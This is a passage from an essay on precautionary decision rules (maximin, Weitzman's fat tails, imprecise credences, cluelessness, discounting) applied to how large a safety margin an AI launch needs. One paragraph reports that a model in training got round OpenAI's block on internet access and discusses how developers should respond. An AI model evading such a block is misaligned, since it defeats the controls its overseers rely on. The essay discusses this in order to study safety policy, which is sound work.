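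The best reason to guard against the worst case is that a regulator who allows one fatal launch won't be alive to write a stricter rule. The people who set safety margins are also likely to be too lax. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives two reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and politicians may put off precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. AI safety margins fit that pattern, since today's voters and shareholders pay for them and most of the people who might benefit aren't born yet.

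### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle specify a harm, the evidence needed before anyone must act, and the required response. Two United Nations documents differ on all three.

| Part | Rio Declaration (1992) | World Charter for Nature (1982) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any potential adverse effect |
| Evidence | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Effects that people don't fully understand |
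| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Don't go ahead |

The Rio version is weak. Hardly anyone objects to ruling out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but the principle doesn't specify how much caution a regulator should require. An AI company could follow it and still keep almost no safety margin. The 1982 version is so strong that it would have stopped most of medicine, because nobody fully understood the effects of anaesthetics or vaccines when doctors first used them.

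A version of the precautionary principle can be strict about one part and lenient about another. This is partly why the versions are hard to place on a single scale, and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that it makes little sense to try. The most defensible version for AI covers only existential catastrophe. It applies when there is a scientifically credible way for a launch to cause one, and it forbids the launch until the developer has dealt with that danger.

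### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin, the simplest rule for guarding against the worst case, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one job pays between $30,000 and $40,000 a year, and another pays between $29,000 and $1 million. Maximin requires choosing the first job, even if the second would almost certainly pay $1 million.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepted in 2006 that maximin is a poor rule for choices like that one. He defended it only under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the worst case must be realistic, so that people don't have to plan for every imaginable disaster. The choice of job fails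 the second condition, because most people care a lot about the difference between $30,000 and $1 million.

An AI launch meets the first condition fairly well, since Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is ten times Jones's baseline figure. But the ignorance isn't complete, because developers know that some systems are more dangerous than others. The condition becomes harder to meet as their tests improve.

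The second condition depends on whose gains count. If well-being has a ceiling, as it does at the higher levels of risk aversion Jones uses, extra wealth adds little, but a cure matters far more to a patient with a year to live. People born in 2300 would lose very little from a short delay, since they would have the technology either way. Maximin therefore suits a regulator who gives weight to future generations better than one who considers only people alive today.

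Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome under the third condition, but it is unclear whether anyone can guarantee something better. A company that holds back its model can't guarantee that humanity survives, because a rival may launch a similar one. Even a worldwide ban on such models would leave the danger of nuclear war. An agreement that bound every developer would come much closer to securing an acceptable minimum than one company's restraint.

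Even where all three conditions hold, maximin doesn't determine how wide the safety margin should be. If extinction is a realistic outcome of launching today, it may still be one after six weeks or six years of testing. A regulator who follows maximin must treat those three launches alike, although the last may be much safer, and forbid all of them for as long as any realistic danger remains.

*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but says the rule is attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating those. The rule matters more when regulators face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities to it. Sunstein thinks they might then do best to follow it.

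### The worst case of delay

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) had earlier made the best-known objection to strong precaution, that it is paralysing because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A strong principle therefore forbids the launch but also the delay, since patients would die waiting. The philosopher Neil Manson went further, arguing that if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, every precaution is forbidden too, since any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run.

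A supporter of precaution can answer Manson with Gardiner's requirement of realism, by demanding a credible mechanism for any harm, whether from launching or from waiting. The claim that a delay might hand the lead to a reckless rival meets this standard, while the claim that it might somehow anger a god doesn't.

The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a fuller answer in 2015. He argued that precautions should be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

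Suppose a regulator will act on any credible route to extinction. If halting one company indefinitely would credibly put a reckless rival in charge, her own standard counts against the halt, and she has to look for an alternative, such as a pause that binds both companies. If six weeks of joint testing would deal with the danger as well as six months would, she should choose six weeks. Steel's second requirement therefore sets an upper limit on the safety margin, whereas maximin does not.

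But his answer doesn't work if every available option has a credible route to extinction. Whether that is true of AI depends largely on whether delay makes catastrophe more likely. If it is true, the regulator has to compare, at least roughly, how likely each route is.

### Peterson's contradictions

Comparisons of likelihood also cause problems. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, because precise versions of it conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) restates and extends Peterson's two results.

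The first result concerns a rule based only on the chance of catastrophe. If one option is more likely to cause a catastrophe, we must reject it. If two options are equally likely to cause one, we may choose either. Suppose two launch plans each have a 90 percent chance of going well. Plan A has a 7 percent chance of killing half of humanity and a 3 percent chance of killing everyone. Plan B has a 3 percent chance of killing half and a 7 percent chance of killing everyone. Both have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so under the rule we may choose B. Yet Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. On that assumption only A is acceptable, so the two requirements contradict each other.

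A supporter of precaution can avoid this fairly easily by dropping the claim that two options are equally acceptable if they have equal chances of catastrophe. Stewart notes that the supporter might want to decide such cases on other grounds.

The second result is harder to avoid because it assumes a weaker rule. Suppose two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and neither risk is negligible. The rule forbids choosing an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe. Peterson shows that this rule conflicts with the idea that a large enough gain can sometimes make up for a little more risk.

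For example, launching now might have a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, an 87 percent chance of curing most diseases, and a 10 percent chance of changing little. Launching next year might change those chances to 2, 28 and 70 percent. If one extra percentage point of extinction risk is enough to trigger the rule, the rule forbids launching now, however valuable the cures are. Someone who thinks the cures could justify that extra risk has to reject the rule.

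Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can compare the value of all outcomes, but precaution is meant for cases in which they can't. It isn't obvious, for instance, how to compare another thirty years of life for everyone now alive with the existence of everyone who might be born later. He also thought Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was too narrow.

Stewart shows that the contradictions still arise without those assumptions. He allows that some events can't be ranked by likelihood and some outcomes can't be ranked by value. Two options can then both be acceptable because neither is better, even though they aren't equally good. To derive the second contradiction, he needs only one pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable. This also answers Steel's objection that nobody could say, except arbitrarily, which increase in danger would exactly offset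 a given gain, because Stewart's version doesn't require anyone to identify an exact offset.

"Incoherent" still seems too strong for the second result. One assumption rules out every exchange of a certain kind, and the other is that at least one such exchange is acceptable, so it isn't surprising that they conflict. But a supporter of precaution must give up one of them. If she rejects every such exchange, she must refuse even a launch that would cure every disease, whenever it adds enough risk to trigger the rule. It is more plausible to give up the absolute ban and use precaution only to settle choices that the estimates leave open.

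Stewart describes a two-step rule of this kind for imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers. The regulator first keeps only the options that are best on at least one set of probabilities in the range. From these, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

Suppose never launching advanced AI is worth 0, a good launch now is worth 10, a good launch next year is worth 9, and extinction is worth −100. Optimists put the risk of extinction at 1 percent for a launch now and 0.5 percent for a launch next year. Pessimists put it at 20 percent and 8 percent. On the optimists' figures, launching now is best, with an expected value of 8.9. On the pessimists' figures, launching next year is best, with an expected value of 0.28, slightly above 0 for never launching and well above −12 for launching now. The first step removes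 the option of never launching and the second chooses launching next year, whereas maximin would have chosen never launching.

The answer is sensitive to the most pessimistic estimate in the range. If the pessimists raise their figure for next year from 8 to 9 percent, the lowest value of that launch falls to −0.81, and under the two-step rule we would never launch. A regulator who uses the rule would keep facing arguments about whose estimate belongs in the range. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his colleagues prefer the reverse order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value, but that again gives precaution priority over any gain.

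Decision-makers could also give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that this kind of risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. One simple rule squares the probability of the better outcome. If a launch has a 99 percent chance of going well and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the good outcome gets a weight of about 98 percent and extinction gets about 2 percent. That would widen the safety margin without making it unlimited.

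### Losses without a limit

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used expected value to justify precaution. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he argued that if the probability of a loss falls too slowly as the size of the loss grows, the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose a disaster costs 2 units with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss:

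2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Suppose the possible losses from a catastrophe are 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Making every loss a million times less likely doesn't help, since each possibility then adds a millionth and there are still infinitely many of them. But if the probabilities are instead 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, they fall fast enough that the expected loss is only 4.

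William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who disagreed with Weitzman, applied such a series to a safety margin in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). He imagines a city that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and forbids building within 100 metres of a fault. If the city also considers rarer earthquakes, the best distance usually hardly changes. In Weitzman's case, the best distance would grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and no distance would be enough.

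Weitzman thought that the probabilities of extreme disasters tend to fall slowly as the disasters get larger, because we have so little experience of them. For the bridge that can carry 800 tonnes, a normal curve put the chance of overload at about 1 in 3.5 million a year. If the average and standard deviation behind that curve come from only ten years of records, an engineer who allows for that in the standard way gets about 1 in 2,000, because the true spread of loads may be larger than the records suggest.

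Weitzman combined 22 climate studies and made a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude". No comparable measurements exist for superintelligence.

An infinite expected loss is hard to believe, though, because only a finite number of people can die. Weitzman dealt with this by putting a large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilization. The expected loss then depends on that value, which in turn depends on whose losses count. In the series where the losses double and the probabilities halve, suppose each unit of loss is one death. If at most 8.3 billion people can die, the expected loss is 34 deaths. If we also count future people and raise the limit to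 10<sup>17</sup>, it is 57. The limit matters much more if each probability is two-thirds of the one before, because the expected loss is then about 39,000 deaths with the lower limit and 34 million with the higher one.

Nordhaus replied that extreme outcomes produce an infinite expected loss only under special assumptions. In his simplified version, consumption is c, and the probability of very low consumption is roughly proportional to c<sup>k</sup>. A smaller k means that economic collapse is more likely. Well-being falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, at a speed set by risk aversion, α. The expected loss is finite as long as

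α < k + 2

With α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, it is finite. With α at 3.5 and k at 1, it is infinite.

Nordhaus also found it unrealistic to assume that zero consumption is infinitely bad for well-being. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting Earth, even if the chance were one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. He would treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He examined historical collapses in consumption and concluded that extreme ones were not common enough to make the expected loss infinite. That evidence has little bearing on AI, because the historical record contains no disaster caused by a superintelligent machine.

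His point about policy applies more directly to AI. Weitzman's theorem describes a danger but doesn't include any action that might reduce it. If no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the possibility of their hitting Earth shouldn't affect what we spend. In the same way, a large expected loss from AI, even an immeasurable one from extinction, supports a delay only if the delay would reduce that loss.

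In his reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. The most useful of those ideas for AI is that improbability alone doesn't justify leaving out the most extreme outcomes, because they may account for most of the expected loss.

### Surprises nobody has listed

A regulator using any of these methods first needs a list of possible outcomes. Hansson says safety factors also protect against unknown ways of failing, which a regulator can't list. In November 2026, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposed a way to allow for them.

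Their method adds a "residual state" to the list of scenarios, to cover any possibility not listed. The decision-maker gives every scenario a weight between 0 and 1, based on how seriously she takes it as a real possibility. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to one, so she can raise the weight of the residual state without lowering any other. She doesn't know how well each option would do in the residual state, but she sets limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another.

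Suppose a regulator lists three scenarios and gives each a weight of 1. Launching now is better than waiting by 3 units in the first and by 2 in the second, but worse by 2 in the third, so launching is ahead by 3 in total. She then adds a residual state in which she thinks waiting is better by between 5 and 20 units. Waiting is clearly better overall if the weight of that state is above 0.6, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, and launching is clearly better if the weight is below 0.15, since 0.15 × 20 = 3. Between those weights, the sum doesn't determine which option is better.

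Dominitz and Manski also apply the weights to minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Among the listed scenarios, the largest shortfall is 2 for launching and 3 for waiting, so launching is also the better choice under this rule. With the residual state included, waiting becomes better once that state's weight passes 0.15, so a fairly small suspicion that the list is incomplete is enough to justify a delay.

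They set maximin aside because weighting the scenarios gives odd results. If every option has positive value in every scenario, giving an impossible scenario a weight of zero reduces each option's value there to zero, which is lower than its value in any possible scenario. The impossible scenario then becomes the worst case for every option, so maximin can't choose between them.

The proposal favours caution only if surprises are worse for launching than for waiting. That assumption is reasonable for a chemical plant, where the alternative is an empty field. With AI, a delay could bring its own surprises, such as a war over who controls the chips. If waiting could turn out anywhere from 20 units worse to 20 units better in the residual state, minimax regret no longer favours waiting at any weight. It favours launching at low weights and gives a tie at higher ones.

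Nobody knows what the weight should be either. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose one, and they plan to study how real decision makers would do it. Their method is still useful because the regulator has to state how much worse she thinks surprises from a launch could be than surprises from a delay. Most appeals to precaution leave this vague.

### Overwhelming evidence of benefit

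William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI preparing for systems smarter than people, proposes a precautionary rule that a developer could apply. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders), he says nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. He thinks a one in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. With 8.3 billion people now alive, that chance amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths.

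He would not accept a launch whose estimated benefits are only 1.1 times its costs. Benefits of ten times the costs might be enough, if the developer is confident it hasn't made a tenfold error. This margin works like an engineer's safety factor, but it protects against mistakes in the argument for launching.

A safety factor of ten gives little protection if the estimate of the benefits is extravagant. Bostrom's 97 percent limit on the risk of extinction assumes that a successful launch would raise the average remaining life to about 1,400 years. Requiring the expected gain to be ten times the expected loss lowers that limit only to 77 percent. If a successful launch would raise the average remaining life only to 60 years, the same requirement lowers the limit from 33 percent to about 5 percent.

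Saunders has a partial answer, because he also requires independent review and similar rigour in estimating danger and benefit. A developer couldn't set a careful estimate of the danger against a guess that AI will let people live for 1,400 years. He also ranks the kinds of evidence about danger. Mathematical proof ranks highest, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A precise theory of the technology ranks second, followed by testing combined with a safety case that scientists broadly accept, and then by extensive tests that try and fail to bring out dangerous abilities. A general feeling that the system is fine ranks lowest.

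When a system behaves dangerously in a test, Saunders gives more credit to developers who understand why and can prevent all similar problems than to those who have only patched that one behaviour. He considers a patch alone unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic. In September 2026, a model in training got round OpenAI's block on internet access. Repairing the block would have been a patch. Saunders would also want the company to know why the model did it and whether it would try something similar elsewhere.

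His principle demands much stronger evidence for launching than for waiting. He says he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction, and considers this the right attitude towards failures nobody can recover from. But a patient who dies during the delay can't recover either. The rule against causing harm is a better defence of his principle, though it gives less support to a government that bans a launch, because the government is preventing someone else from helping the patient rather than simply declining to help.

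Saunders would prefer to require a safety case showing that the risk is below an acceptable level, however beneficial the system might be. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to provide one, so he settles for weighing safety against benefits, including the benefit of using AI to reduce other risks. This requires the estimates that precaution was supposed to avoid, but it puts the burden of their uncertainty on the developer. If the developer's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it should wait even if the benefits look ten times as large as the harms.

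## When distant effects cannot be foreseen

Saunders wants developers to allow for errors in their estimates, but a developer may have no estimate of how a launch will affect people in 2300. This is a problem of epistemic accessibility, which is how well people choosing now can foresee an outcome or assign it a justified probability. Some people conclude that the distant future should hardly affect today's safety margins. They can agree that a death in 2300 is as bad as a death this year and still doubt that anyone can tell which margin would prevent it.

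Almost everyone accepts that limited knowledge can lower the probability a regulator gives to an effect. More controversially, limited knowledge might justify discounting later effects in general, or leave the regulator with no probability to use.

### Best on the evidence or best in fact

Suppose an AI system has a flaw that will kill thousands of people in 2300, and no test available today could reveal it. On a fact-based view of reasons, we have a reason not to release the system, although nobody knows it. On an evidence-based view, we have no such reason, because only what our evidence supports can count for or against a choice.

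The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, yet she knows that A isn't the best drug for him. If what she ought to do depended only on the facts, she would knowingly be making a mistake by prescribing A.

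A launch decision can have the same structure. Suppose launching an AI system now is worth 10 if the system is safe and −100 if it has a fatal flaw, while never launching it is worth 0. A year of testing would reveal whether it has the flaw. Testing is worth 9 if the system is safe, because the benefits come later, and −1 if it isn't, because the tests cost money. The regulator knows that testing isn't the best option in either case, since she should launch a safe system at once and drop a flawed one without paying for tests. But if she puts the chance of a flaw at 10 percent, testing has an expected value of 8, compared with −1 for launching now. Most safety margins are like this. An engineer who doubles the strength of a bridge, for example, expects that the extra steel will probably be unnecessary.

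Greaves's *Cluelessness* keeps both an objective and a subjective sense of "better". One act is objectively better than another if its consequences are better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher given the agent's probabilities when she chooses. Only the subjective comparison can guide a regulator, so the hidden flaw can make a release turn out terribly without making the decision to release unreasonable.

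This doesn't allow the regulator to ignore unlikely disasters. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than another does, even if it is very unlikely either way. By that definition, extinction is a foreseeable effect of a launch whenever we have good reason to think that waiting would make it less likely. A company also gains no advantage under the evidence-based view by refusing to investigate. In the example, a year of testing is worthwhile precisely because of the regulator's ignorance.

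### Discounting for what a model leaves out

We usually blame people less for effects they couldn't foresee. Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, imagines an employee who calls in sick. A colleague has to do more, and the boss, who urgently needed a report, stays late, misses a date and quarrels with her partner. The employee is responsible for the colleague's extra work but hardly for the quarrel, since he didn't know about the date. Minz Woo concludes that we may discount effects on future generations to the extent that we are uncertain about them.

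A regulator who used this argument would have to avoid counting the uncertainty twice. If she has already halved the weight she gives a harm because it is only half as likely, she shouldn't halve it again because she is less responsible for it. Low probability is also a poor excuse for imposing a known danger. Someone who points a gun with a thousand chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger can foresee that the stranger might be shot.

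The same philosopher, who now spells his name Mintz-Woo, later gave the discount rate a better foundation in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019). He starts from the fact that every model for comparing policies leaves some events out. He allows a discount for such an event only if its probability doesn't depend on anything in the model and, once it happens, the rest of the future has the same value whichever policy we chose.

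For a climate policy, an asteroid that killed everyone would meet both conditions. Suppose one policy would produce 100 units of welfare in 2090 and another would produce 80, but there is a 10 percent chance that something like an asteroid will have ended humanity by then. The expected difference is 90 percent of 20, or 18 units, whatever value we put on a world without people. The philosopher John Broome would rather list every outcome with its probability and value, which is more transparent. Mintz-Woo replies that a discount rate gives the same ranking without requiring the modeller to assign a value to extinction.

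His example discount rate for climate policy is 0.12 percent a year. It combines a 10 percent chance of extinction from other causes by 2100, a 1 percent chance that people have left Earth, and a 1 percent chance that those who stay no longer depend on the climate. At that rate, a harm 100 years from now keeps 89 percent of its weight, compared with 37 percent at a pure time preference of 1 percent a year.

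A discount rate based on probability also means something different from one based on pure time preference. Parfit complained that discounting for probability misrepresents our view, because it implies that later harms are less important when we only think them less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that the rate only tells us how to weigh costs and benefits in a present decision. A future harm can count for less in that decision and still be just as bad when it happens. If a regulator learned for certain that people would exist in 2300 and that her decision would still affect them, Mintz-Woo's discount would vanish, but a discount based on pure time preference would not change.

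His figures don't transfer to AI. An AI catastrophe lies outside a climate model, but an AI safety margin is meant to prevent one. Excluding AI, Ord's estimates put the risk at about 7 percent a century, or 0.08 percent a year. At that rate, the whole future would be worth about 1,300 present years. A six-week delay that cut the risk by one in 11,000 would then be justified, even if the delay were as bad as losing six weeks of human existence. The rate may still be too high, because advanced AI could make pandemics and wars more or less likely, and they would then fail Mintz-Woo's first condition.

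Mintz-Woo cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's warning against believing any model that puts explicit probabilities on events 100 to 200 years away, and tentatively suggests extending the near-term rate beyond that point, but isn't sure this is justified. At 0.08 percent a year, 93 percent of the future's total weight lies more than a century ahead. Nearly all of the case for the margin would therefore rest on a period for which no probabilities support the rate.

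### Effects that cancel

The priest Johann Kühberger said that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the story to introduce an argument James Lenman made in 2000. If we judge acts by all their consequences, most of what matters lies in a future we can't see. We would then be clueless, with no adequate basis for judging which option has the better overall consequences.

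Trivial acts raise the same problem. In Greaves's example, someone helps an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children some of them conceive. Everything those children do is then a consequence of helping her. These effects grow over time, because each generation includes more people who would not otherwise have existed.

The unforeseeable effects of an act don't actually cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, their total will be about 80 units from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800. Greaves accepts that we can hardly ever be much more than 50 percent confident that one act is objectively better than another.

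But these effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. We should give both the same probability, so together they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and we can judge the act by the effects we foresee.

Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than another. The principle can give contradictory results. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the book's colour. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if we list ten colours, it is one tenth. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower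 version must be true, because without one we couldn't give an unfamiliar coin an even chance of landing heads, and doctors couldn't draw the usual conclusions from medical trials.

That seems right in the dictator case, because the two stories are symmetrical and there is no other plausible way to divide up the possibilities. A six-week delay to an AI launch will also change who is born, and one of those people may start a war, but that possibility is no reason for or against the delay.

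### Reasons that do not cancel

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem when we have some reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, which might speed up economic growth or worsen overcrowding. These arguments rest on different evidence, so we can't assume that they balance as the two dictator stories do.

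Delaying an AI launch is more like distributing bednets than helping an old lady cross the road. It gives safety researchers more time, but it may also give a careless rival the lead, and these effects won't necessarily balance out.

The regulator could act on her best guess, and Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. But if 10<sup>17</sup> people could still be born, a net change in extinction risk of one in a billion is worth 100 million lives in expectation. She would therefore have an overwhelming reason to delay if she thought delay even very slightly more likely to help than to harm, and an overwhelming reason to launch if she thought the reverse. It is hard to believe that her evidence is precise enough to support either judgement.

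Mogensen therefore combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities in the range. He compares the bednet charity, which by one estimate saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with a charity that spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. The bednets look far better on their immediate effects, but once we include long-run effects, the treat may have the higher expected value on some reasonable probabilities. A donor who wants to do the most good may then choose either. Mogensen concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that accounts for long-run effects and the extent of our uncertainty and still favours the bednets, though he doesn't claim that nobody could find one.

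The same reasoning could leave a regulator free to keep a six-week margin or abandon it. The problem gets worse as the number of future people grows. Suppose the regulator cannot tell whether a delay raises or lowers extinction risk by one in a billion. If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, that uncertainty amounts to about eight expected deaths, which other effects of the delay would easily outweigh. If 10<sup>17</sup> future people count too, the same uncertainty far outweighs all the other effects.

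### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Our lists of possible effects are also incomplete. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. He probably wouldn't have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We know there are important possibilities we haven't considered, a position philosophers call conscious unawareness.

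Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the future is so poor that neither careful calculation nor an informal best guess can show which actions do more good overall. The organisers of a contest to critique his argument wrote in *Announcing* that the argument had received little public response and no definitive rebuttal.

Greaves and MacAskill would handle unawareness by adding a catch-all state for everything we haven't thought of, much as Dominitz and Manski add a residual state. Adding this state may change the probabilities, but they see no need for a different kind of decision theory. Discovering a better option later doesn't make our choice among the options we knew about unreasonable.

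The catch-all creates no difficulty if unknown effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, but the medieval reformer had no way to check whether they were. Greaves and MacAskill also think uncertainty strengthens the case for research and for saving resources until people know more. This gives some support to a safety margin that includes research, because researchers might use the extra time to find an outcome missing from the list. How much the margin is worth depends on whether waiting creates new dangers.

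### Setting unknown effects aside

Another response is to decide by the effects we do understand. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this common-sense idea into a formal rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In their version of the charity example, saving a child with bednets is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30 percent if the donor pays for the wish, but somewhere between 30 and 80 percent if she pays for bednets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the bednets, so neither option is better across the whole range of probabilities. If we set future generations aside, the bednets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

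Kollin and colleagues think this generally favours the near future, because we usually know more about it. A regulator who understood how a delay would affect people alive today, but not people in 2300, could set the margin by calculations like those of Jones or Bostrom. She wouldn't have to deny that people in 2300 matter just as much.

With AI, though, living people face the catastrophe too. If she can't tell whether a delay makes it more likely, she can't tell whether the delay is good for most of them. An online discussion also titled *Bracketing cluelessness* makes the related point that unawareness may prevent us from comparing even the effects we first thought we understood. The simplest form of bracketing sets aside each person for whom the better option is unclear. The people left would include patients who will die this year without a treatment the system could provide, and who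 would gain from a launch on almost any estimate of the danger. Their interests would then decide the matter for everyone, which seems a poor way to choose a safety margin.

Another flaw of this simple form is that it can lead us to choose an option that is certain to produce less in total. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Carl, depending on something nobody can estimate. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men A would leave out. B always produces 20 units in total, compared with 11 for A. But since we can't say which option is better for Ben or for Carl, under the rule we disregard the effects on both men and choose A because it is better for Ann.

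Kollin and colleagues prefer to find the largest groups for which one option is clearly better. Here that group is all three people, so they favour B. Even this version can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A regulator who followed such rankings one at a time could end up accepting a plan worse than the one she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this with an extra rule for planning sequences of choices, though they aren't confident that it is the best one.

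### Does the effect of preventing extinction last?

Defenders of acting for the far future reply that the distant effects of extinction are unusually easy to foresee in one respect, because extinction is permanent. To design a tax system that benefits people in 2300, we would have to predict centuries of politics. If humanity dies out before then, the human population in 2300 will be zero.

Later events could still cancel the effect of preventing extinction. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models how such effects fade over time. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life in expectation. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, but what Tarsney calls an exogenous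 nullifying event could later cancel its effect. For example, humanity might die out from another cause, or a new civilization might arise even if ours had ended.

If p is the increase in the chance of survival, v(t) the value of civilization in year t, and r the yearly rate of nullifying events, the expected gain has the form

p ∫ v(t) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

With a constant yearly value v, this equals pv/r. Suppose civilization produces ten billion years of healthy life each year. If r is 1 percent, the pandemic research does more good than the health programmes when it raises the chance of survival by more than one in 100 million. If r is 0.1 percent, the threshold falls to one in a billion. The rate matters even more if value grows as people spread into space. When value grows with the cube of time, halving r makes the gain 16 times as large.

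Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future looks robust if one maximizes expected value and accepts tiny probabilities of enormous gains, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. The reply to Thorstad had the same weakness when it relied on a small chance that humanity would become extremely safe.

Cluelessness is uncertainty about whether there is a benefit at all, whereas fading influence only makes the benefit smaller. Kollin and colleagues cite Simon Friederich's argument that we can know extinction would be terrible without knowing which actions prevent it. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on dangerous viruses could help someone build a weapon, and public warnings about catastrophes could give malicious people ideas.

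Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to claim that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. If 10<sup>14</sup> people could still be born, every $100 would then save 100 lives in expectation. This figure would fall to 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets, only if the risk of an AI catastrophe and the share of that risk removed by the $1 billion were each as low as one in 100,000. They think such low numbers would be unreasonable as a single best estimate, and they also doubt, though less confidently, that any reasonable range of probabilities includes them.

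Kollin and colleagues consider this confidence unjustified. Their strongest point is that safety work could backfire. Small positive estimates only weaken the case for it, while a credible estimate that it would lose lives could leave us clueless about whether to do it. But some precautions have many more ways to backfire than others. Testing a model for a dangerous flaw before release has few obvious ways of making extinction more likely, as long as the tests are secure and don't take long. A long pause by a single company has at least one, since a less careful company may overtake it. A regulator could reasonably be clueless about the pause and still have good reason to require the tests.

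## What is known about the probability of an AI catastrophe

The value of a test or a pause depends partly on how likely a catastrophe would be without it. Serious estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to more than 10 percent. Physicists once calculated a safety margin against the end of the world using much better evidence than anyone has about AI, and they still weren't entirely satisfied with the margin.

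### The margin against igniting the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalls studying the problem and finding such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

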